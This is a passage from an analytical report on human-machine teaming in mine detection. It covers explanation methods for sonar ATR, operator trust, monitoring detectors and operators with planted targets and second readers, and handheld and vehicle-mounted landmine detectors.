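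Subtraction gives the shadow 0.55 and the highlight 0.20, but these don't account for the whole score because the two cues work partly together. Some programs instead use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among those who produced it. The program averages what each region adds over every order in which it could reveal them. If the contact scores 0.05 with both regions hidden, the values are

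shadow = ½[(0.70 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.35)] = 0.60

highlight = ½[(0.35 − 0.05) + (0.90 − 0.70)] = 0.25.

The values add up to 0.85, which is the rise from 0.05 to 0.90. A real image has too many pixels to test every combination, so programs group the pixels into regions and estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, leave the image intact and use the network's internal signals to work out which areas raised the score most.

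Even with an accurate heat map, the operator may not be able to tell whether the ATR is right. A boulder of the right proportions could also score 0.90 based on its highlight and shadow, so the map would look sensible even though the alarm was false. A map is more informative when it shows that the network responded to something irrelevant, such as the edge of the image. Even then, the contact could be a mine, because a network can give the right answer for a bad reason. When the ATR misses a mine, there is no alarm for a heat map to explain.

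Researchers test heat maps mainly for faithfulness, meaning how well a map reflects what the network does. A map can therefore be faithful even when the network's decision is wrong. One test deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the score falls. Van Looy's master's dissertation, *Can we trust this prediction?*, compared three explanation methods on 20 sonar images and two networks. One network produced more faithful and more concentrated maps with every method. Grad-CAM and a related method gave clearer maps than LIME, which hides random groups of regions. An operator's impression of the ATR could thus depend on which explanation method the designers chose.

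### Heat maps in front of operators

The most direct test on sonar is by Richard and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*. They started from the premise that minehunters still hardly accept ATR, although it performs almost as well as human experts, and that its complexity makes its answers hard to understand. Operators classified synthetic aperture sonar images with several levels of assistance, from none to an ATR that explained its answers with heat maps.

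The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they slowed responses. Half the operators still saw some use in them. According to an earlier account of the work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, the researchers measured the probability of correct classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken, and the operators' opinions and preferences. Both abstracts give the direction of the results but not the operators' scores or how many operators took part. The number of operators matters because a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a small group, like Setter's 12 radar analysts.

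The slower responses are a drawback for a crew with limited time. Under the rule for deciding when to switch an ATR off, a feature that adds reading time has to raise the hit rate by at least the same proportion. If heat maps add 10 per cent to the reading time and don't improve the hit rate, the crew examines about 9 per cent fewer contacts and finds about 9 per cent fewer mines. Displaying the map only when an operator presses a button would limit this loss and still serve those who want the map.

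### The case for explanations

Heat maps may be more useful to the people who build and test an ATR than to its operators. *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust* (2024), a talk about mapping the seabed for mine countermeasures, argues that heat maps and displays of uncertainty can reveal biases in the network or its training images, so that engineers can choose better images and retrain it. An engineer can look at hundreds of maps and notice that the network often responds to one bay's sand ripples, whereas an operator sees one map at a time and has to decide about one contact. The talk also argues that such methods build users' trust, which is different from making users more accurate.

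Explanations can improve decisions in other tasks. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle-selection task, people used the adviser more accurately and reached correct decisions faster when it displayed more of the reasoning behind its advice. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) also reports benefits from showing more reasoning. That study added feedback intended to match people's trust to the adviser's reliability, but this did not make them use the advice more accurately.

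These results are compatible with those of Richard and colleagues because explanations differ in how much they let a person check. A framework from the US Army Research Laboratory distinguishes showing what a system is doing, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. A heat map shows only the reason for a detection, and only by highlighting pixels. When an adviser recommends a vehicle because it can arrive soonest, a person can compare the arrival times and catch a mistake.

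An object's height could provide a reason of that kind, because an ATR could calculate it from the length of the object's shadow. A display could draw the measured shadow, state the height and compare it with the heights of known mines. The operator could then see at once if the software had measured the wrong shadow or merged two shadows. A boulder as tall as a mine would still pass as a mine, so the explanation would expose only some errors. This display is a suggestion, and it would need the same kind of test that Richard and colleagues gave heat maps.

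### More trust without better decisions

An explanation can make operators more willing to accept an ATR's alarms without helping them tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose the liberal ATR marks 9 mines and 238 harmless objects, and the operator accepts 80 per cent of the true alarms and 20 per cent of the false ones. The operator then reports 7.2 mines and 48 harmless objects. If an explanation raises acceptance to 90 and 34 per cent, the operator reports 8.1 mines and 81 harmless objects. The operator's d′ on the marked contacts is about 1.7 in both cases, so only the criterion has changed. The navy may welcome the extra 0.9 of a mine, but it could get the same result by telling operators to accept more alarms. An informative explanation would raise acceptance of the true alarms while leaving acceptance of the false ones at 20 per cent.

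Surveys can't distinguish between these cases. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed people from the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network about a collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. They looked at still images of two traffic situations, first without the assistant and then with its recommendation and a display of how much speed and rudder had influenced that recommendation.

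Participants viewed the assistant favourably but cautiously. On a five-point scale, they typically disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, and were neutral about positive statements. Their trust was almost the same in a simple encounter and in crowded traffic, and did not differ significantly by age or experience at sea. In their comments, they expected the assistant to save time and give young officers confidence, but worried about faulty sensors, distraction and loss of skill. One feared that an officer "would stop thinking by himself".

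The survey shows what mariners hope for and fear, but not whether the explanations affected their trust, because everyone saw the explanations before answering the trust questions. Participants also said they had seldom changed their plans because of the assistant. This doesn't show that they were unwilling to follow it, since the assistant was always right and most participants had already assessed the situation correctly. Testing for over-reliance would require wrong recommendations, and testing for under-reliance would require cases that people get wrong without help.

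People's stated trust in automation can also be a poor guide to how they use it. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported in 2026 that aviators' answers to trust questionnaires were not enough to predict their use of automation. Aviators complied with it more when their workload was high, and were more likely to hand over some tasks than others. Minehunters under pressure may similarly accept boxes that they would question when less busy, whatever they think of the ATR.

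The closest evidence from under water is *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats. Participants' use of the automatic cues matched the cues' accuracy reasonably well, but the cues did not improve detection or classification at the times of day when people were most alert. Trust in the cues fell as people grew tired or used them for longer, but detection with the cues did not get worse with fatigue. The cues may therefore be worth keeping for the end of a long watch, even though operators would probably report trusting them least then.

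Tired participants in that study also became more confident in their false alarms. This is a problem for any display where operators rate their confidence so that a program can merge their judgement with the ATR's. A program calibrated on rested operators would give too much weight to a tired operator's mistakes.

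## Monitoring the operator and the detector during use

Crews can't correct errors they don't know about, and they learn the truth about only a few of their contacts. Suppose the liberal ATR from the earlier examples screens 1,000 contacts, 10 of which are mines. An operator reviews its alarms and accepts 84 per cent of the mines and 16 per cent of the harmless objects among them. The crew then inspects about 46 contacts and finds seven or eight mines. Nobody inspects the other 954 or so, which include two or three mines.

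The crew's records list its false alarms but none of its misses. If a tired operator accepted only 60 per cent of the mines the detector marked, the crew would miss the rest and might conclude that the enemy had laid fewer. Misplaced trust is just as hard to see, because an operator who has stopped checking unmarked images leaves the same records as one who checks them all and finds nothing. To learn more, a navy has to estimate performance without knowing which contacts are mines, or create test contacts whose identity it already knows.

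### Measuring the difficulty of the seabed

One way to create such contacts is to draw mines into the sonar images during the mission. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software company SeeByte does this. A program estimates the shape of the seabed from a sidescan image, places a computer model of an object on it and traces the paths of the sound to calculate the object's highlight and shadow. A neural network then makes the result look like an image from the same sonar. The ATR processes the altered image, and the program counts hits and misses. Repeating this at random positions produces a map of the ATR's hit rate across the image.

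In the published example, the hit rate was lower among marine growth than on flat seabed. The calculation takes between half a second and a minute for an image of 1,000 pings, depending on the accuracy required, so a vehicle can do it as it travels. If the ATR finds 20 of 25 mines inserted in one patch, its estimated hit rate there is 80 per cent, give or take about 16 percentage points. With 400 insertions, the uncertainty falls to about 4 points. After the calculation, SeeByte's mission software can send the vehicle back over the difficult areas before it returns.

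The map also depends on the vehicle's direction of travel. Guerneve and colleagues found that a complete map requires two passes at right angles, which takes more time. Most of their examples came from simulated missions, so they don't show how well the map predicts the ATR's hit rate on real mines. The map covers only the shapes in the program's library, and it measures the ATR without the operator.

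A second SeeByte program sorts patches of seabed, each three metres square, into groups with similar texture. Before the mission, an operator looks at typical patches and gives each group a name, such as "sand ripples" or "marine growth". In a test on six simulated seabeds, the program's precision was 85 per cent. These labels may help an operator more than a hit rate would, because they suggest what might be hiding a mine.

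*Towards Real-Time Search Planning in Subsea Environments* (2017) used a simpler method, labelling the seabed easy, moderate or difficult for minehunting according to the strength of the returning sound in sonar data from a 2015 exercise near Boston Harbor. The researchers assumed but did not test that these labels would match minehunting performance, whereas SeeByte's map at least comes from running the ATR.

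### Estimating errors from the software's output

A navy could also estimate the ATR's accuracy by averaging its confidence in its answers. If the average is 95 per cent, the ATR should be wrong about 5 per cent of the time. According to *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this method tends to overstate performance because a network's confidence can stay high when the background changes, even as its accuracy falls.

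One method estimates the network's error rate by comparing its output with the shares of targets and clutter in its training data. The estimate is based on how much probability would have to move between the classes to make the two match. On measured radar data, this worked better than averaging confidence and other existing methods.

The rarity of mines would cause problems for this method on sonar. If 20 per cent of the training images showed mines but only 1 per cent of the contacts at sea were mines, the share of mines in even a perfect ATR's output would be 19 percentage points lower than in the training data. The method would count that difference as errors. A navy could correct for it only if it knew roughly how common mines were.

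An overall error rate can also hide a rise in misses. If an ATR starts missing five more of the 10 mines among 1,000 contacts, its error rate rises by only half a percentage point, and five fewer false alarms would leave the rate unchanged. Zang and colleagues note that unlabelled data generally can't determine a detector's true performance without further assumptions.

Software can flag individual images that are unlike its training data, instead of estimating an error rate. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a survey, describes null space analysis, a method researchers have used to detect unknown objects in sonar images. In each layer of a neural network, some of the variation in the input doesn't affect the output. An image with an unusual amount of this variation is probably unlike the training data. The method did better on sonar images than two general-purpose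 alternatives.

Such a flag might reveal a new type of mine on flat sand, where a difficulty map would show no problem. But it would also mark unfamiliar wreckage and fishing gear, adding false alarms. It can't help with a mine that the prescreener has discarded.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues plan to test this with Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns from experts' decisions (*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, 2026). The second model looks for patterns in the program's errors and estimates how reliable its advice is in each situation. The published experiment is only a baseline. Its 35 participants, mostly students, classified ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect without AI help, so the benefit is still unknown.

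In the running example, the liberal ATR leaves 753 contacts unmarked, and on average one of them is a mine. If a second model could pick out 75 of them with a 50 per cent chance of including that mine, an operator would reread 150 contacts for each mine recovered instead of 753. But training such a model requires many examples of missed mines, which a navy would have to get from exercises or simulation.

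### Retraining and Project AMMO

A navy that finds its ATR performing badly can retrain it. *Similarity-based data mining for online domain adaptation of a sonar ATR system* (de Bodinat, Guerneve and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for doing this during a mission. The program selects training images that look similar to the current seabed and trains the ATR further on them. In simulated environments, this worked better than the usual practice of selecting the examples that are hardest for the network, but it required regular input from an operator. Retraining an ATR on its own unchecked answers would avoid that work, but errors could accumulate from one update to the next.

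The US Navy's Project AMMO does this on a larger scale. Software from Domino Data Lab combines data from sidescan sonar and cameras, and lets the Navy monitor how well its detection models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. The company says that updates that used to take up to six months now take days. The project began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) reports that Domino received $16.5 million for the project in 2025, when the work was already expanding beyond mines. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports that the Navy awarded the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026 to expand the project.

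Military sources broadly support the claim about speed. During an exercise in autumn 2023, the AMMO tools cut the time needed to update models by 97 per cent, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. At that rate, an update that had taken six months would take five or six days. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that updates took less than a week and that vehicles could receive them remotely when they surfaced.

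Domino Data Lab (2024) itself at first reported smaller reductions, from 12 months to two weeks for retraining and from six months to another two weeks for installing the new model on vehicles. Its *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days for each. Some of the differences probably arise because the sources count different steps.

There is much less evidence on how well the updated software finds mines. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the project had helped halve the time it takes to search the seabed. Missions used 10 fewer sailors and were two days shorter, though sailors still reviewed images. These are large savings if crews find as many mines as before, but none of these accounts gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Latent AI, another of the project's suppliers, quotes Commodore Shaun Lieb saying that the Navy updated its models while "remaining confident in their performance".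 DIU's *Arize Ai* lists validation among the steps before a model returns to service, but gives no standard the model must meet.

Faster updates can also make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose an old ATR finds 90 of 100 mines, and the 10 it misses are all on rippled sand. The operator has learned to search unmarked ripples closely and finds eight of those mines, so together they find 98. After an update, the ATR finds 95, but the five it misses are on mud, which the operator no longer checks. Together they now find 95, three fewer than before the update.

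The operator may not discover this before the next update. Under the simple learning rule with a rate of 0.1, an old estimate keeps about a tenth of its weight after 22 outcomes. Inspections could supply 22 outcomes for alarms within days, but a crew may not learn of a single miss in that time. A navy could tell operators which seabeds and mines an update affects, and give them a short practice set before they use the new version, which would mean weekly practice if updates are weekly. The navy should also check each new version on mines that the old one found, since a detector can improve on average and still miss some of them.

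### Official tests

Independent military testing could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on AMMO, but the available reports concern other equipment. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) assesses the mine countermeasures package carried by some of the Navy's littoral combat ships. The package includes an uncrewed boat that tows a minehunting sonar. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, published in March 2026, concludes that the office cannot determine whether the package is effective because it lacks data on a laser mine detector and a mine neutraliser, both used from helicopters. The Navy supplied records of their use in the fleet, but these were insufficient. The report does not assess ATR, so it doesn't show whether the sonar software works well.

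The Navy declared the package operational in March 2023, before testing was complete. It ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal year 2025 and does not intend to complete the outstanding ones. Before the 2023 declaration, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the Navy improperly declared three of the package's systems operational before finishing their tests, according to Defense Daily's *DoD IG*. Retired captains told Military Times, in *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), that the new ships were less effective than the minehunters they replaced. The Navy's top officer defended the equipment in Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026). Better test data would have helped to settle this dispute, which came shortly before the Hormuz clearance.

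### Planted targets and artificial alarms

Planted targets can test the operator as well as the software. In the 2011 exercise Noble Mariner, NATO minehunters searched an area where organisers had laid dummy mines and decoys. Pavlovic, Ho and colleagues sent eight Canadian observers, who found that a British ship with a modern wideband sonar detected and classified more mines than the other ships (*Scoping Study on DRDC Toronto Future Research Regarding Naval Mine Countermeasures*, 2012). Dummy mines test every step from survey to identification, but they are expensive to lay and recover.

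Drawing targets into the images costs less and can continue throughout a mission, but it tests only how those images are read. Targets inserted before the ATR runs test the software and the operator together, while targets inserted afterwards test the operator alone. A navy can choose whether to put boxes around the targets it inserts afterwards, but some need to appear without one to show whether the operator still searches unmarked images.

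Planted targets also let a navy give operators feedback on misses. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) reports four experiments on adding artificial signals to the display and telling operators how they performed. A Canadian defence report, *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators*, lists feedback, rest breaks and direct supervision among the effective ways to sustain attention, but notes that these may be impractical in real operations. Planted targets remove one obstacle to feedback, because the navy already knows the right answer.

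Planted mines may lead operators to expect alarms to be correct more often than they are on real contacts. If a navy adds 30 planted mines to the 1,000 contacts and the liberal ATR marks 27 of them, about 13 per cent of all alarms will be correct. Without the planted mines, the figure is under 4 per cent. Feedback should therefore report results for planted and real contacts separately. Planting also makes mines less rare, so the hit rate measured with planted mines would probably overstate the hit rate on watches without them.

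An operator might also dismiss a real mine as another test, or a test mine inserted into the image might cover a real object. The display should therefore identify each test mine as soon as the operator has answered, and then show the original image.

Artificial alarms with no target are a worse way to keep operators alert. Adding 50 to the liberal ATR's 247 alarms would reduce the share that are mines from 3.6 to 3.0 per cent, and the earlier experiments suggest that false alarms slow people's responses and can make them miss more targets. A vibration against the skin, the subject of the Canadian report on drone operators, could prompt an operator without pointing to a contact. It should therefore damage trust in the ATR less, though frequent vibrations could be distracting.

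### How many targets a test needs

A crew that finds every planted target may simply have been lucky. If its true hit rate is p, and each target is an independent test, its chance of finding all n targets is pⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is at least p, the test needs enough targets to make that chance no more than 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

For a hit rate of 95 per cent, this gives 58.4, so the crew has to find all of 59 targets. For 99 per cent, it has to find all of 299.

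A test that allows no misses also fails many good crews. A crew with a true hit rate of 99 per cent would find all 59 targets only 55 per cent of the time. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer but longer.

| Misses allowed | Targets needed to show at least 95% | Chance that a crew with a true hit rate of 99% passes the 95% test | Targets needed to show at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
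| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Showing a 95 per cent hit rate separately for three types of mine on four types of seabed would take at least 708 targets, 59 for each combination. The targets must also be different enough to count as separate tests, because 59 copies of one cylinder on the same patch of sand would provide little evidence about mines elsewhere.

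Testing the software alone is quick because a computer can run a new model on hundreds of stored images, but testing it with an operator takes much longer. An operator who stands two watches a day, with four planted targets in each, sees 48 in six days. If the Navy then updated the ATR, the operator would not have seen even the first 59 targets with the old version. Pooling several operators' results would solve this, but would measure their average and could hide one who was doing badly.

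### How planted targets differ from real mines

The calculation also holds only if planted targets are as hard to find as real mines. A recently laid dummy may be clean and fully exposed, while a mine that has lain on the seabed for months may have sunk into it or gathered marine growth. Organisers also tend to know what they are laying and need to recover it afterwards, whereas an enemy can choose an unfamiliar mine and a place where sonar works badly. Results can also depend heavily on the shapes in the test, as with Zhang's detector, which did far worse on spheres than on rings.

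An inserted image may contain clues that a real one lacks. The noise around the object might be slightly too smooth, for example, or its shadow might have an unnaturally sharp edge. Operators could learn to recognise these flaws, as could an ATR trained on images from the same simulator. Both would then do better on the test than on real mines.

Differences between dummy targets and real mines can easily distort a crew's measured hit rate by more than the statistical uncertainty. If a crew finds 98 per cent of exposed mines but only 70 per cent of half-buried ones, and a third of the real mines are half buried, its true hit rate is about 89 per cent. A test with only exposed targets would give 98 per cent, however many targets it used. Navies could reduce this problem by leaving some dummies in place for months and by having people outside the crew choose the targets and their positions.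 They could also add real mines recovered in earlier clearances to their image libraries.

### Second readers

A second reader provides some information about misses without any planted targets. If one operator finds a mine that another dismissed, inspection confirms it and reveals the miss. The overlap between their finds can even provide an estimate of how many mines neither found. If the first operator finds A mines, the second finds B and both find M of the same ones, then

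estimated total = A × B / M.

Suppose the first finds 16 mines, the second finds 15, and they have 12 in common. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 19, so about one should remain.

This formula, which biologists use to count wild animals, works only if the readers' misses are independent. Imagine five of the 20 mines are buried so deeply that neither reader can see them. Of the other 15, the first reader finds 12 and the second finds 10, including eight that the first also found. The estimate is then 15 mines, and the readers have found 14 between them. The crew would think one mine remained, when there were six. An ATR can serve as the second reader if the operator searches the full image before seeing any alarms.

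Second readers take time and add false alarms. For example, two operators might each find 84 per cent of the mines and raise false alarms on 16 per cent of the harmless objects, with a correlation of 0.7 between their evidence. If the crew inspects anything that either of them reports, its hit rate rises to about 92 per cent and its false-alarm rate to about 24 per cent. Among 1,000 contacts that include 10 mines, the crew would find an average of 0.8 more mines and raise about 80 more false alarms, and each image would be read twice. A navy short of operators could use second readers on a random sample of images, but a small sample would seldom contain a missed mine.

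### Watching the operator

Measures of the operator's state might give a warning before anyone misses a mine. Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at part of an image, and the display could then show that part again before moving on. Brain activity might help show whether the operator noticed what they were looking at. Hillyard and Johnston studied this activity in *Event-Related Brain Potentials as Predictors of Target Detection Performance*, using a simulated passive sonar display, where people watch for faint traces of sound. But an operator would have to wear sensors throughout the watch and would probably need a calibration session first, as Barngrover's volunteers did.

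Asking operators to rate their own workload and confidence is easier but may not reveal a problem. In the baseline experiment by Schulze and colleagues, average accuracy was 77 per cent in one scenario and 85 per cent in another, but participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the two. When participants made errors, they tended to choose the less threatening answer, and in the scenario with lower accuracy they identified only 60 per cent of the suspect ships.

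Any automatic monitor of the operator will also raise false alarms. If an operator's attention lapses 5 per cent of the time, and the monitor detects 80 per cent of the lapses but gives false warnings in 10 per cent of the other periods, only about three warnings in ten will be correct. An operator who is repeatedly interrupted while working well may start to ignore the monitor. Using the warnings to choose which images a second person rereads would avoid those interruptions but take up that person's time.

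Shortening operators' turns at the console might help nearly as much as monitoring them. At Noble Mariner, Pavlovic and colleagues found that sonar operators stood watches of up to six hours, alternating an hour at the console with an hour off. Vigilance research suggests that attention declines after about half an hour, and they note that little evidence supported the hourly rotation. They called the analysis of sonar data the weak link in minehunting and proposed studying the schedule. Half-hour turns would require more handovers but no new equipment, and researchers could plant targets to test whether operators missed fewer mines.

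## Mine detection on land

On land, a soldier with a handheld detector stands beside the suspect ground, sweeps the sensor over it and listens for a signal, whereas a minehunter at sea usually works far from any mine, reading sonar images that a vehicle has already recorded. If the soldier sweeps the sensor over a mine too high or too fast, neither the soldier nor any software has a signal to interpret, and both miss the mine. Their errors are therefore much less independent than those of an operator and an ATR that examine the same finished sonar image. Tantum, Morton and colleagues (2012), in *Investigation of the effects of operator technique on handheld sensor data*, note that the operator's experience may affect the quality of handheld data more than that of vehicle data.

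With vehicle-mounted radar, the operator judges what the software flags instead of holding the sensor. Drone surveys are most similar to minehunting at sea, because analysts check the images after the flight.

### Breaching and clearance

The seriousness of a missed mine depends on the purpose of the search. In a breach, troops open a lane through a minefield so that a force can cross, often under fire. Commanders accept some risk of missing a mine because waiting is dangerous too. Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training*, observed 18 soldiers learning to use a US Army handheld detector. With no time limit, soldiers took between 35 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes to search a lane 15 metres long and 1.5 metres wide. At those speeds, searching a path through a minefield 100 metres deep would take 4 to 25 hours.

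Humanitarian clearance returns land to people who will farm it and live on it, so it has to find practically every mine, even if that takes months. The United Nations' International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) cover this work but not breaching. They call for "all reasonable effort" rather than a required hit rate, and that effort ends when further resources would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected", as quoted in the *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* leaves national authorities to define that effort in their own standards.

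Under these standards, a country can release suspected land in three ways. It can cancel the suspicion after a non-technical survey, which relies on interviews, records and observation from outside the area. It can reduce the area after a technical survey, in which teams enter part of it with detectors, dogs or machines. Or it can clear the ground completely. Surveys can save a great deal of clearance work. GICHD (2011) cites a study of 15 programmes in which only 2 per cent of 292 square kilometres of physically cleared land had been contaminated. In April 2026, UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) included a session on implementing a new IMAS land release framework.

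### How expert deminers search

In 1991 the US Army tested a new metal detector, the AN/PSS-12, before issuing it. Soldiers found nearly all the mines with plenty of metal, but only 3 per cent of dummies of the M14, a small plastic anti-personnel mine with hardly any metal. The psychologist James Staszewski then looked for people who did better with the same detector. He studied two experienced operators in *Information processing analysis of human land mine detection skill* (1999). According to Scientific American, they were Floyd Rockwell, a Vietnam veteran who cleared mines for a humanitarian group, and Rockwell's protégé. Staszewski filmed them on an Army range as they searched for disarmed mines, and recorded where they moved the detector head.

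Both operators found far more low-metal mines than soldiers had in the Army's tests, using a different technique from the one the Army taught. They swept the detector at about one foot per second, rather than the three the Army taught. When they heard a signal, they moved the detector head around to find where it started and stopped. This gave them a mental outline of the signal, which they could compare with outlines they remembered from earlier mines. The outline can help distinguish a mine from a nail, whereas a single beep shows only that there is metal nearby.

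Staszewski (2002), in *Mine detection expertise and training based on expert skill*, turned these methods into a course and tested it on Army engineers. Twenty soldiers who had just finished standard training found 57 per cent of the dummy mines. They found 91 per cent of the metal anti-tank mines and 74 per cent of the metal anti-personnel mines, but only 40 per cent of the low-metal mines and just 16 per cent of one low-metal type, the M14. One group then practised the expert techniques for 12 to 15 hours each, with immediate feedback, and found 94 per cent of all the mines. Its hit rate on M14s was more than six times the control group's. Eight soldiers from the trained group later searched a gravel road for real mines with disabled firing mechanisms. They found 97 per cent, including every M14, and each soldier found at least 90 per cent.

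Staszewski also writes that the trained group's overall hit rate was three times the control group's. That would put the control group at about 31 per cent, far below the 57 per cent the two groups scored together before the training, so the trained group's own improvement is probably a better guide to the training's effect. The report describes no extra practice for the control group, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hours of practice rather than the expert technique.

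A shorter course at Fort Polk in September 2001 left much less time for practice. Soldiers searched a lane with the old technique, took a 20- to 30-minute class, practiced for a few minutes, then searched again with the new technique. An officer who ran the course sent Staszewski the results.

| Mine | Type | Found with old technique | Found with new technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15 | Anti-tank, metal | 56 of 75 (75%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
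| M16 | Anti-personnel, metal | 54 of 75 (72%) | 58 of 62 (94%) |
| VS 2.2 | Anti-tank, low-metal | 66 of 225 (29%) | 159 of 186 (85%) |
| PMA3 | Anti-personnel, low-metal | 106 of 300 (35%) | 215 of 248 (87%) |
| M14 | Anti-personnel, minimal metal | 65 of 375 (17%) | 235 of 310 (76%) |

The counts imply that 75 soldiers made the first search and 62 the second. The 13 who apparently dropped out can't explain the improvement, because the hit rate on M14s would still have been 63 per cent if they had returned and found none. But the soldiers seem to have searched the same lanes twice, so they may have remembered some positions. Staszewski's report gives no false-alarm rates for any of these tests, so some of the gain could also have come from soldiers being more willing to call a signal a mine. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because a soldier who sweeps badly often hears no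 signal at all.

Staszewski reports in *Cognitive Models of Human Expertise and their Scientific and Practical Value* that the Army adopted this course and a later one for a more advanced detector.

### What an automatic detector lacks

The experts were good at gathering evidence as well as interpreting it. When a beep was ambiguous, they chose the next sensor movement to resolve it. An ATR that scores a finished recording can't do this. It may be better than a person at matching a known pattern, but it can't match the full pattern if the recording contains only one edge of a mine's signal.

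This limitation comes from how people use the software, and engineers may be able to remove it. The expert technique consists of steps that soldiers learned within hours. Staszewski reports that Herman Herman, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, built an autonomous robot that used the same steps and had begun testing it in the field. Until such robots are reliable, operators and detectors would work better together if the detector could prompt the operator to sweep again, instead of only reporting whether it has found a mine.

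### A handheld detector with radar

The AN/PSS-14, the detector in Schweitzer and colleagues' study, combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. The radar sends radio waves into the soil and receives echoes from buried objects whose electrical properties differ from the soil's. Software converts each sensor's signal into a separate sound. The radar sound plays only if the metal detector registers some metal, though the amount can be too small to trigger the metal sound. A mine with no metal could therefore trigger neither sound.

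Soldiers learn to hold the detector's head parallel to the ground and no more than two inches above it, and to overlap each sweep with the last by a third of the head's width. When they hear a metal signal, they trace its edges to find its centre, then make short sweeps there with the radar. Repeated radar signals mean a mine and no signal means harmless metal, but only if the soldier has swept correctly. The radar thus filters out metal fragments that the metal detector picked up. Daniels, in *Ground Penetrating Radar for Buried Landmine and IED Detection*, reports reductions of up to 7 to 1 compared with a standard metal detector, apparently in false alarms from such fragments.

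Many trainees didn't use the filter as intended. Some ignored the radar and used only the metal detector. Others heard no radar signal but marked a mine anyway because "there must be something there". They relied too little on the lack of a signal, but this was partly reasonable. The radar's response changed with the speed and length of the sweep, instructors demonstrated different speeds, and the trainees could not be sure that their own technique was good enough to make the lack of a signal informative. Their confidence in the spots they marked hardly changed over the week.

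The test also encouraged a very liberal criterion, because soldiers had to find all nine mines in a lane to pass and there was no limit on false alarms. One soldier passed by laying 63 markers. Six of the 18 soldiers still failed their first attempt. The recorded hit rates are not very reliable, because instructors sometimes took over the detector during practice and often judged by eye whether a marker was close enough to a mine.

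Soldiers also lost skill without practice. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which operators who had not used the detector for a month or more found 73.6 per cent of test mines, and 98.6 per cent after refresher training.

### Radar on a vehicle

The US Army's Husky vehicle pushes a wide radar array along a road to find buried mines and bombs. Its software recognises possible targets in real time and marks their positions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army upgrading ground penetrating radar system for detecting IEDs*. Army Technology reports that the operator sees two- and three-dimensional views of what is underground.

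Researchers have mostly tested the software without the operator. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, built a scoring tool for mine-detection radars that calculates hit rates, false-alarm rates and ROC curves. Five institutions compared their algorithms on data from a vehicle-mounted radar in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection* (2018), which notes that comparisons on this scale are rare. Throckmorton, Torrione and colleagues did include people in *The efficacy of human observation for discrimination and feature identification of targets* (2004). They trained students to recognise mines in radar data, compared the students' performance with that of two algorithms, and asked the students which features had led to each decision so that engineers could build those features into software.

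In *A Spatial Display for Ground-Penetrating Radar Change Detection*, Quimby (2013) studied how an operator and a vehicle radar work together. The experimental vehicle drove itself along a route it had travelled before, compared the new radar data with the old and stopped when it detected a large enough change. The operator then judged whether something was buried there.

The original display arranged the data by time and distorted the shapes of objects. Quimby placed the same data on a map and tested both displays on 30 volunteers from a research laboratory, who judged 102 scenes with each. Correct answers rose from 66.6 to 69.7 per cent, and misses fell from 18.5 to 13.1 per cent of all scenes. By subtraction, false alarms rose from 14.9 to 17.2 per cent, so people had also become more willing to report an object. Still, the map helped more than most of the changes to confidence scores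 and explanations that researchers have tried, perhaps because it improved the evidence itself rather than how the software's output was presented.

On the original display, ground that the radar had not covered also looked the same as empty ground. Quimby gave missing data its own shade of grey. An operator who can't tell the two apart may take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the ground is clear, even where the detector never scanned it.

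The vehicle's developers told operators to investigate every stop. With the map, volunteers could reach a hit rate of about 95 per cent while dismissing roughly half of the false alarms. If the vehicle stopped 100 times for 10 buried objects, investigating every stop would mean 90 unnecessary digs. Following the volunteers' judgement would cut these to about 45 but leave, on average, one object in the ground every two runs. A commander in a hurry might accept that risk, but a humanitarian organisation probably would not.

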